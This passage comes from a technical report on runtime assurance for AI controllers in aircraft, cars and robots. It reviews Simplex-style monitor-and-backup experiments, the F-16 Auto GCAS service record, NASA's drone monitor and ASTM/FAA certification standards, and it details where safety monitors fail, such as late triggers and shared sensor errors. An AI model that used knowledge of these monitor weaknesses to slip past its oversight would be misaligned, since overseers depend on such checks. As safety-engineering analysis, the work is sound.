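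Maderbacher and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated water tanks. Neither tank could hold more than 0.8 metres of water, and if the second fell below 0.12 metres, it had to reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The primary controllers were deliberately crude. One never added water, so the backup had to step in each time at the last moment before the deadline. Another added water constantly. The safe set soon stopped growing, but the backup still had to close the valve repeatedly, because enlarging the safe set removes only needless takeovers and these were necessary.

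In the second test, a simulated car drove around the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. It had to stay on the track and leave the kerb within 2 time units of touching it. The backup steered to the centre line and stopped. Each time the monitor enlarged the safe set, it tried to add a region around the new state, and the size of that region mattered:

| Size of region | Backup used, in 15,000 cycles | Successful enlargements |
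|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A larger region saves later calculations but is harder to prove safe, so the backup takes over more often.

An ordinary decision took about 10 milliseconds, and one that enlarged the safe set took up to a second. A simulated car can wait that long, but a real one would have to use the backup in the meantime and benefit from the result on the next lap. Repairs were far slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, and Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making them in a simulator before deployment. The simulated car could also change speed instantly, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a car that needs room to stop.

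*Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, tries to make a driving monitor less cautious by giving it some of the AI's perception. The earlier version used a laser scanner and braked fully for any dangerous obstacle the AI had missed, even one in the next lane. The new version uses the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

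The paper proves that the car stays as safe as before if the AI misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right. If it gets both wrong, the risk rises. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both errors occur, the risk of a crash is 10 per cent with the old monitor and about 50 per cent with the new one. The paper argues that a car needs correct lanes anyway, which is reasonable for a single fault. But the AI finds lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so sun glare, for example, could cause both errors at once.

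The experiments could not test this, because the paper assumes that all sensors work, lane estimates are correct and obstacles stand still. The simulated roads had clear weather and no traffic.

### Earlier tests of returning control

Two older studies still provide useful evidence on systems that return control to the primary controller. In 2019, Desai and colleagues used SOTER to protect a drone that patrolled a simulated city. The drone had the location of every obstacle, and there was no wind. Separate monitors protected its flight controller, route planner and battery. On one short loop, the unprotected flight controller took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The backup alone took 24 seconds, and the combined system took 14.

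In a longer test, the simulated drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. Desai and colleagues count 109 takeovers that avoided a possible failure. They also report 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had sent the command to switch, but the computer did not run the backup program in time. The system failed on 24 per cent of the occasions when a takeover was ordered, or 31 per cent if the 109 takeovers include the crashes.

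The safety theorem assumed that every program would run on schedule, but the test used an ordinary operating system that could not guarantee this, so the crashes do not show that the theorem was wrong. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they left that for future work. They also report that the primary controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time, but without the number of crashes, this figure would make the test look more successful than it was.

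In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested dynamic Simplex in the CARLA driving simulator. The primary controller was a neural network with three cameras, and the backup was the simulator's autopilot. A second network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, decided when the backup should take over. The researchers compared the slow search that decides when to return control with a simpler rule that considers only the next step. Each system drove each of four tracks 30 times. The table shows how many of its 120 runs each system failed to finish.

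| System | No fault | Camera blocked permanently | Camera blocked at times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 32 | 72 | 34 |
| Autopilot alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Switching without return | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Return by the simple rule | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Return by search | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The search made clearly better decisions than the simple rule when a camera was blocked. Without faults, it also returned control less often. On the city-centre track, for example, it did so 2.4 times per run, compared with 4.5 for the rule. With 500 search steps, each decision took an average of 0.94 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. Cutting the search to 100 steps reduced the average time to 0.38 seconds but lowered the average safety score from 1 to 0.95.

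The autopilot's failures are more troubling. It never finished the suburban track, and the neural network never finished the city-centre one. The combined system did well because it could choose whichever controller suited the road. This is useful, but runtime assurance needs a backup that works wherever the monitor might switch to it. The blocked camera was also an easy fault to handle, because it did not affect the autopilot.

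### Retraining the AI after a takeover

A takeover also provides information about the AI's mistakes. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan, Grosu and colleagues used this information to retrain a neural network while the backup was in control. At each step, they simulated the effect of the network's command and penalised the network if the backup could not have recovered from the result.

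One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. When the backup took over, it braked, turned to a safe heading and drove on until there was plenty of room to return control. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs it was in control for an average of 16 seconds, longer than an entire typical run, which took 14 seconds.

Phan and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by running the network without its backup from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable command in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached the target in 970 runs and proposed such a command in only 8. Continuing the original training for 3 million steps helped less. The improvement from retraining was not steady, and after 20,000 updates the network's average score was worse than at the start. The obstacles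 were in the same places throughout, so the network may partly have learned that particular course.

A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The backup could only turn the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already given. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600. The improvement was large, but the test started with a very poor controller and assumed that the monitor could observe the patient's full state.

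A monitor that corrects an AI's commands during training without penalizing it can leave the AI dependent on the monitor. Phan and colleagues found this when they used two methods to train networks to control an inverted pendulum. In one, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement as if it had been its own. In the other, the network received a penalty for the original command. After a million training steps, they tested both networks from 1,000 starting positions. The network trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalized network never did in 500 steps. Two different training algorithms gave the same result.

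Later designs use the backup as a teacher. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the backup corrects a pretrained network that keeps learning on the real machine. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) extended this to a network that can learn from scratch, and tested it on a real four-legged robot. The network learns from its own experience in an inner region and from the backup's experience nearer the safety limits. As the robot gets closer to those limits, more of the training examples come from the backup.

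Mao and colleagues criticise earlier designs, including Neural Simplex, for assuming that the backup is safe even when the real world differs from its model. Their monitor acts at the edge of the inner region, which leaves room for computing, communication and actuator delays. As printed, the trigger requires a measured state to lie exactly on that edge. Measurements taken at intervals will usually miss the exact moment of crossing, so the software has to check whether the robot has left the inner region.

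### Comparing the results

The studies in the table measured mostly different things. The table gives the racing car's results for the smallest region size and the simulated road car's results from the search with a permanently blocked camera.

| Experiment | Safety result | Time under the primary controller | Takeovers or returns | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wheeled robot, looking 15 periods ahead | No violations | Not reported | 70 takeovers | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst |
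| Simulated racing car | Proved for the model | About 99% | Backup used in 123 of 15,000 cycles | About 10 ms, or up to 1 s to enlarge the safe set |
| Simulated drone | 34 crashes in 104 hours | Over 96% | 109 takeovers | Not reported |
| Simulated rover | Proved for the model | Roughly 95%, estimated from run lengths | Takeovers in 456 of 10,000 runs | Not reported |
| Simulated road car | 6 of 120 runs unfinished | Not reported | 2.2 to 4.2 returns per run, depending on the track | About 1 s to decide on a return |

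Across the studies, excessive caution reduced performance. On the drone's circuit, switching between controllers avoided about 70 per cent of the time lost by always using the backup. On the motorway track without faults, the road car typically took 291 seconds with the neural network alone, 607 with the autopilot alone and 362 with the combined system, which avoided nearly 80 per cent of the time lost by using only the autopilot. For the racing car and the wheeled robot, the primary controller also had more freedom when the monitor used a larger safe set.

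The other figures are hard to compare. The number of takeovers depends on how often the primary controller makes mistakes, and the researchers chose or created most of those mistakes. A large share of time under the primary controller can mean that the controller is good, that the monitor is precise or that the monitor acts too late. Computing times come from different processors and cover different tasks. The failures also differ in kind, from an unfinished drive to a robot that strays 4 centimetres too far from its path.

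### How strong this evidence is

Experiments are good at exposing false assumptions. The switching rules for the wheeled robot and the drone both had proofs, but tests showed that the robot's model left out too much of the real motion and that the drone's backup could miss its deadline. A certifier should therefore want tests on the actual machine, with its final software and operating system, even when the proof is complete.

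The same experiments are much too small to show that the failure rate is low. At the longest look-ahead, the wheeled robot had 70 takeovers without a violation. If these were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. All 70 were responses to one kind of fault on three circular paths. Only 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs tested the backup. Even with no collisions in those runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.7 per cent, and only for that set of obstacles.

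Few of the tests included realistic sensor failures. SOTER assumes accurate state estimates, Neural Simplex assumes that the monitor has access to the whole state, and *Synergistic Simplex* excludes sensor faults. The wheeled robot had noisy sensors, but the fault was injected into its steering commands. None of these studies reports what happens when both the AI and the monitor rely on a plausible but wrong sensor reading, which is one of the most important common-cause failures in the hazard budget.

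Zheng and colleagues argue that testing before deployment always leaves a gap, because open environments produce situations nobody anticipated, and that runtime assurance should close it. Tests of the monitor leave a similar gap. Researchers could narrow it by separately reporting how many independent situations required a takeover, how many of those the monitor missed, and how many takeovers were unneeded. In a simulator, they can identify unneeded takeovers by replaying each run with the monitor switched off.

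## What operating experience shows

The systems in those experiments ran for hours or days, whereas the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since 2014. It has the fullest public record of any runtime assurance system. Auto GCAS stops pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

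The system took almost 30 years to reach the fleet. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, traces it to a mid-1980s prototype that worked but needed better data storage than operational aircraft then had. The expected savings eventually persuaded the Pentagon. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

### How Auto GCAS decides to pull up

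Auto GCAS simulates its backup manoeuvre on board instead of looking up a safe set. According to Niedober (2014), the software uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map and projects the aircraft's path across it. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system takes over when the projected recovery path meets the terrain profile ahead, which is raised by a safety buffer.

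The F-16 uses the same escape manoeuvre every time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing, and pilots understand it. Designs for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Designs with several manoeuvres often wait until only one would still work, then fly it. Waiting reduces unnecessary takeovers but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre goes wrong.

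In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Spoken warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

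Unusually, nobody doubts that this takeover was necessary. It also shows why a warning is not enough. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) had argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that accident rates would not fall much further without systems that fly the aircraft out of danger themselves.

### Why preventing collisions came last

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of precedence:

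- Do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at an excessive angle of attack.
- Do not interfere. The recovery must not start during a landing. The pilot must be able to choose the level of protection or turn the system off, and the terrain data must be accurate enough to avoid nuisance recoveries.
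- Prevent collisions. The system must recover the aircraft when the projected path meets the buffered terrain, and stop as soon as the danger has passed.

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance, though it looks odd for a collision-avoidance system. Pilots can switch the system off, which helps explain why. Suppose a more sensitive version could prevent 99 per cent of ground collisions instead of 98, but its extra false alarms led 5 per cent of pilots to fly with it off. It would then prevent only about 94 per cent.

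Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. Its ability to avoid false alarms was the biggest reason they trusted it. They also liked that the recovery matched their training, and they valued two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as a takeover approaches. The evidence is limited because they were test pilots rather than front-line pilots, and because co-author Mark Skoog had also co-written the paper on the system's design and flight tests.

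Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots can trust the system too much. A pilot who believes it will always step in may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. An AI trained with the monitor running could learn the same habit, much as the pendulum networks in the last section came to depend on their backup.

Auto GCAS also has two protection settings. The normal setting has buffers that suit most flying. The minimum setting has smaller buffers for low-level flight, where the normal ones would cause nuisance recoveries, but it gives the pilot less protection.

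### The 1.5-second criterion

Before deciding how late the takeover should come, researchers had to find out when pilots would consider it too early. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. Each pilot began a hard recovery on reaching a personal comfort limit, then rated its timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. Lyons and colleagues explain that the anxiety rating helped to identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

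The researchers measured timing as time available, which is how long the aircraft could delay a hard recovery and still just miss the ground. They did not count a takeover as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the limit as 1.5 seconds from impact, but in a steep dive that would be too late to recover. The same official says the designers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available.

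Earlier systems used height instead of time. The table shows why that works badly, using the example of an aircraft diving towards flat ground at a constant 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) with its wings already level.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull-up | Height at 0.25 s available | Height at 0.8 s | Height at 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 134 m | 159 m | 214 m | 284 m |
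| 60 degrees | 480 m | 524 m | 619 m | 740 m |

A system that always acted at 524 metres would be just in time in the steep dive, but in the shallow dive it would act with 3.9 seconds available, more than twice as early as pilots accept.

The criterion also limits the total margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the recovery to 1.5 seconds. If those errors had required two seconds of margin, the engineers would have had to improve the map or the sensors, because pilots would not have accepted an earlier takeover.

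According to Lyons and colleagues, the time criterion stays the same for all aircraft because the calculation of time available already accounts for each aircraft's recovery performance. This should help as the system spreads to more aircraft, although engineers still have to model and test each aircraft's recovery separately. Lockheed Martin planned to begin fielding the system on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types.

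### Faults and gaps in protection

Auto GCAS can itself cause a crash if its data are wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a failed navigation system leads it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A set of hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management checks for single faults that could have such effects.

Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which is the right response with a pilot aboard. But each rule that blocks a recovery creates a gap in coverage. During refuelling, at very low speed or after a sensor failure, only the pilot can prevent a collision. An uncrewed aircraft would need another backup for those conditions or have to avoid them.

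### Twelve years of results

Before the system entered service, its developers tested it on 103 flights, during which Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 fails. But the flights averaged 16 recoveries each, and many of those recoveries were probably alike.

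NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) has the latest count, from 2 December. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it. The company's website has the same figures, so he may have been repeating an earlier count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) also lists 11 aircraft, but quotes a speaker who puts the number of people saved at 15.

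These counts exclude crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. Even if the system had missed none, 12 successes would show only that the rate is below about 22 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues trace that figure to the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent, so it is a design estimate rather than a result from service.

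There is even less public evidence on unneeded takeovers. The military aviation website Fighter Sweep quotes a pilot from the 422nd, a US Air Force test squadron, who recalled three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 flying hours. Pilots complained early on about recoveries during strafing, when they dive at a target on the ground. According to the same pilot, these happen when an aircraft comes in slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, but not when it flies the attack as planned. The pilot still wished the system had been available in 2011. So at least some pilots have tolerated more false alarms than the earlier warning about a single false pull-up suggested they would.

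A rough calculation shows how rarely a takeover is needed. Air Combat Command says more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year for 12 years, the 12 saves would be one per 120,000 hours. Three nuisance recoveries per 1,000 hours would mean about 360 for every save. The flying hours are assumed and the nuisance rate comes from one pilot's recollection, so the true ratio could be very different. But if the primary controller seldom makes a fatal mistake, most of the takeovers that even a good monitor triggers will be unneeded.

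### How far the record applies to an AI

The F-16's record shows that a monitor can wait until the last second, take over from a capable controller and save the aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how safe an AI would be behind the same monitor, because a trained pilot rarely needs the monitor to intervene. The hazard budget earlier in this report used a rate of one demand per 1,000 hours for an AI. At that rate, the fleet of 600 would have 120 demands a year instead of about one. If the monitor failed on 2 per cent of demands, those failures would destroy about one aircraft every 50 years with human pilots and more than two a year with AI.

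The causes of demands also differ. When a pilot passes out or becomes disoriented, the terrain map and navigation system are unaffected. An AI may rely on both, so a single position error could make it fly towards a hill and also keep the monitor from detecting the hill. An AI also cannot be relied on, as a pilot can, to notice and interrupt a faulty recovery.

The 1.5-second criterion would need new evidence too. It works because alert pilots pull up earlier, so a takeover is a sign that something is wrong with the pilot. An AI with precise control might routinely fly to within half a second of the limit and turn away safely, and the monitor would interrupt it every time. Researchers could measure when a particular AI turns away, as they did with the pilots in 1995, but retraining might change that timing. But designers could choose an earlier takeover and accept some loss of performance,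 because there would be no annoyed pilot to switch the system off.

### Fighters flown by AI

AI has flown modified F-16s, though with humans aboard. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). The aircraft belongs to the VENOM programme, which adds an interface to the flight controls of standard F-16s without changing their core software. VENOM builds on flights of the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind test aircraft that an AI agent had flown in a dogfight.

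In the VENOM aircraft, a pilot monitors the AI and can change between human and AI control with a switch. This resembles a Simplex design with a human as both monitor and backup. DARPA's announcement does not describe an automatic monitor, give the limits on speed or height, report how often pilots took control, or specify whether Auto GCAS remains active while the AI is flying. The tests therefore add little to the public evidence on monitors, although the Air Force may hold much more.

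Reports on the X-62A have the same gap. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, describes a 2026 test. After a simulated missile warning, the AI turned and descended to escape while two pilots kept their hands off the controls. This is some evidence of the AI's skill, but not of how quickly the pilots could have stepped in.

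A human monitor needs a larger margin than an automatic one. Suppose a safety pilot takes two seconds to recognise a dangerous dive and pull up. In the 30-degree dive in the table, the aircraft falls 200 metres in that time and needs another 134 to recover, so the pilot must start reacting at 334 metres. Auto GCAS could wait until between 214 and 159 metres. To be sure of recovering, a safety pilot must therefore interrupt some dives that the AI would have ended safely.

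### NASA's independent monitor for drones

NASA has tested an automatic monitor on small drones. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes 115 flights, most of them by an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot that nobody had verified to a high standard. A separate onboard computer monitored for hazards and could command the autopilot to change what it was doing. If several hazards occurred together, the most urgent response took priority.

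| Hazard | Trigger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Poor satellite navigation | Satellite count or position uncertainty at a preset failure level | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle | Within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |

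The monitor also estimated the danger to people below by combining the chance that the drone would lose control with the chance that the falling drone would injure someone, allowing for wind, crowd density and the shelter of buildings. According to *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, project experts filled in the main probabilities for loss of control by hand. These estimates are useful for ranking responses, but a certifier could not treat them as measured failure rates.

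Before flight, the team ran 92 bench test cases chosen to exercise every rule in the risk model. The first run exposed a design error, and all 92 passed after the engineers fixed it. The software also reports when its input messages are out of date and it can no longer recommend a valid response, but the drone still needs a rule for what to do next.

In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the monitor only recorded what it would have ordered. This is an easy way to find unneeded takeovers before they can disrupt a flight. On one flight in March 2022, the estimate of remaining battery life fell below its threshold, and the monitor recommended landing throughout the rest of the route. The team had set thresholds to provoke alerts, but Ancel and colleagues also note the battery estimate still needed calibration.

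In the next 54 flights, the monitor's commands went to the autopilot. On one flight, the monitor commanded two hovers near buildings, then a diversion to a landing point, then an immediate landing. After each response, the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and switched the monitor back on. The buildings and crowds existed only in software, and the team raised the estimated chance of losing control by entering a constant strong wind.

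The last of those four responses shows a weakness in a fixed order of priorities, even though the monitor worked as its designers intended. The drone was between two buildings and above a dense virtual crowd. The monitor ranked landing above hovering, so it commanded the drone to descend there. A controlled landing does less harm than a fall, but it would probably be safer for a working drone to move away from the crowd first.

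The 50-foot trigger would also need checking against a margin budget. The monitor compares the drone's position with the obstacle map twice a second and issues recommendations once a second. At 10 metres per second, a drone could travel up to 5 metres before the monitor detected the obstacle and up to 10 more before it issued a recommendation. Since 50 feet is about 15 metres, the drone would have almost no room left to stop, though a slower one would have enough.

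The design's main limitation is that its backup modes, landing and hovering, are part of the same commercial autopilot that the monitor checks. If the autopilot freezes, the monitor can detect the missing heartbeat and order a landing, but the frozen autopilot would have to carry it out. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system would need an independent, highly assured controller for such failures.

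One unplanned event showed that protective systems can also interfere with each other. As the drone approached a virtual building, its radio signal to the ground station weakened. The autopilot's own safety feature sent the drone towards a landing point before the monitor could order a hover. The pilot intervened and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. No harm followed, but the two systems had not been coordinated, and NASA later studied how its monitor should share decisions with a system that avoids other aircraft.

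## What standards require and what a certifier asks

Auto GCAS is a military system and NASA's drone monitor was an experiment, but a company that wants to sell a civil aircraft with an AI controller has to convince an aviation authority that the aircraft is safe. The most relevant standard is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM developed it with drones in mind but says parts of it may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual approach, design-time assurance, in which engineers show before flight that each piece of software and hardware will work as intended.

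### The trusted parts

F3269 calls the AI a complex function and surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function, which is the backup. Every component except the AI must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that engineers developed it with acceptable rigour.

The input manager takes in both assured and unassured data, checks them, and passes only assured data to the other trusted parts. One check, dynamic consistency, compares independent measurements using a known model of how the machine behaves. For example, if an unassured satellite receiver shows a drone climbing 30 metres in one second while a trusted pressure sensor shows 2 metres, the input manager rejects the satellite reading because the drone cannot climb that fast. The measurements need to be independent because two heights from the same receiver would agree even when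 they were wrong.

The AI's command is also unassured data, and a monitor that tests each command has to read it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, describe a draft in which the command went straight to the monitor and the switch. The working group was still debating whether to send it through the input manager first. The input manager would leave the command unchanged but could catch one that was out of date or malformed before it corrupted the monitor. Designers may also build these checks into the monitor and the switch.

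The monitor can watch the AI, the behaviour of the "larger system", or both. The applicant defines the larger system, which might be a whole aircraft or only its engine. In a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center, for example, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence, to keep it from continuing over a populated area. This monitor needs the aircraft's position but no information about the AI.

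### How rigorously to develop them

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a rule under which engineers determine the design assurance level that the AI's function would have needed, then develop the trusted parts to that level. If a failure of the function could be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and backup all need level A. The standard's published scope is looser, leaving the level to a safety assessment.

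The rule moves the hardest assurance work from the AI to the parts around it, so it is most useful when those parts can be simple. A monitor that compares an aircraft's height with a terrain map can plausibly reach level A. But if only a neural network can detect the danger, the monitor needs one too, and engineers have to find level A evidence for that network, which is the problem the monitor was meant to avoid.

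Small drones may need much less assurance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate for small-drone systems that could lead to loss of control, and it encourages companies to gain experience with such lower-risk uses first.

### Coverage at every operating point

Under F3269, designers describe the conditions in which they want the AI to operate, using whatever dimensions matter, such as speed or sensor range. Each operating point must have a monitor that can detect the AI's misbehaviour and trigger a suitable backup, and a backup that can keep the larger system safe. If either is missing, designers must add it or forbid the AI to operate there.

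Suppose a drone's monitor can detect obstacles up to 60 metres away, but only in daylight. One second after an obstacle comes into view, the backup starts braking at 5 metres per second squared, and then it hovers. The backup can hold the drone's position in winds of up to 10 metres per second.

| Operating point | Monitor | Backup | May the AI fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, daylight, light wind | Works, since stopping takes 37.5 m | Works | Yes |
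| 25 m/s, daylight, light wind | Too late, since stopping takes 87.5 m | Works | No |
| 15 m/s, night, light wind | Cannot see obstacles | Works | No |
| 15 m/s, daylight, wind of 12 m/s | Works | Cannot hold position | No |

This design covers speeds up to 20 metres per second. It also needs a separate trigger for when conditions approach the limits of what it covers. If the wind is rising, the drone has to land before the wind reaches 10 metres per second, because nothing can safely take over above that speed.

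ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), in a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions, defines a system's coverage as the overlap between monitor coverage and backup coverage. Monitor coverage is everything that at least one monitor covers, and backup coverage is everything that at least one backup covers. Read literally, these definitions would count a drone as covered if it had an obstacle monitor and a backup that only landed it when the battery ran low, although landing might not avoid the obstacle. The word "suitable" in the description by Nagarajan and colleagues rules out this case, so the certifier should ask for matched pairs of monitors and backups.

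### When monitors disagree

A machine with several monitors may receive conflicting recommendations, for example to climb away from an obstacle and to land because the battery is low. F3269 requires the safety monitor to send the switch a single, unambiguous choice. Designers must provide a clear order of priority, but the standard does not prescribe one. The 2017 edition advised designers to consider the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and how long each recovery takes.

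Five monitors can produce 31 combinations of alarms, and the right response to a combination may differ from the right response to any single alarm. NASA's drone descended towards a virtual crowd because landing outranked hovering, which shows why engineers need to examine the combinations. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors as a subject for further research. ASTM allows an aircraft to carry several separate runtime assurance systems only if they don't compete to control the same output.

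### What ASTM leaves to the applicant

F3269 distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the machine must never cross, from the trigger threshold, which designers derive from them. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The bounds and the threshold can vary during operation, but designers must determine them during design.

ASTM does not give a formula for the threshold. The 2017 edition came closest, by adding the delays in the sensors, monitor, switch and backup to the time the aircraft takes to respond. The threshold has to leave at least that much time, and designers may add a buffer. The 2021 edition includes a worked timing example in an appendix but does not cover the size of the safety margins or the integration of hardware and software.

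To comply, an applicant derives requirements from the standard, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies that the system meets them. A design could complete these steps and include every required part, yet still have an evaluation model that switches too late, like the double integrator's monitor that switched only once h was negative. Compliance is good evidence about the architecture, but the applicant still has to supply the proof and the margin budget.

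### NASA's recommendations

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations to inform the FAA and the bodies that draft standards. They want a runtime assurance scheme to be simpler than the function it watches, and never less rigorously assured. Several of their points fill gaps that F3269 leaves:

- Engineers should derive the monitor's specification from the safety analysis and be able to trace each requirement to the code and back.
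- The safety assessment of the aircraft should include any hazards that the monitor itself adds.
- The conditions that designers assumed for the monitor and the backup should match those in which the aircraft will really fly.
- Engineers should verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might hand over control.
- The system should record monitoring data, so that investigators can look for early signs of trouble as well as the causes of incidents.

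Brat and Pai also suggest that a more critical monitor may be allowed more false warnings. This is reasonable for warnings but less so for takeovers, which can themselves cause harm, so the hazard budget is a better guide than criticality alone.

### The FAA's questions about runtime assurance

In its roadmap, the FAA treats runtime assurance as a research topic and asks three questions about it. The first is whether engineers designed the evaluation model correctly, a question F3269 leaves open.

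The second question is why the backup is not the primary controller, if it can guarantee safety. For many machines, the backup can only perform a rescue. The F-16's pull-up, for example, cannot complete a mission. Where the backup could do the whole job more slowly, as on the SOTER drone's circuit, the applicant has to show that the AI controller's extra performance is worth the extra risk. The third question is how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee, which also depends on a model of the machine.

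For now, the FAA handles AI through issue papers written for each project. Under the roadmap, a position paper on specific uses of AI was due in early 2026, but formal advisory circulars had no date. The roadmap estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical AI might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report from June, assessed runtime assurance among other techniques but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The work it reports ended in 2024.

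### A level A case: steering along the runway

In July 2026 the FAA published a more detailed study by researchers from GE, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unusual images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A flight management system compares the three estimates and instructs the autopilot.

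The hazard assessment considers two kinds of failure. The steering data may disappear, or they may be wrong without anyone noticing. Paul and colleagues classify both as catastrophic during landing, so they assume level A. They then argue for three claims, called the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are exploring for software that existing standards cannot handle:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the system.
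- Correctness: the finished network meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing in the network beyond what the requirements call for can have an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can trace a network's individual weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to harm and write a requirement to address each. For example, they require the training data to include all known variations of distorted images so that the network can cope with them. The filter handles images unlike the training data.

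The network can still be wrong on ordinary-looking images, and a single unit cannot detect such an error on its own, so the design has three units. The flight management system must also announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Innocuity therefore depends partly on equipment outside the network, which engineers can certify under existing standards.

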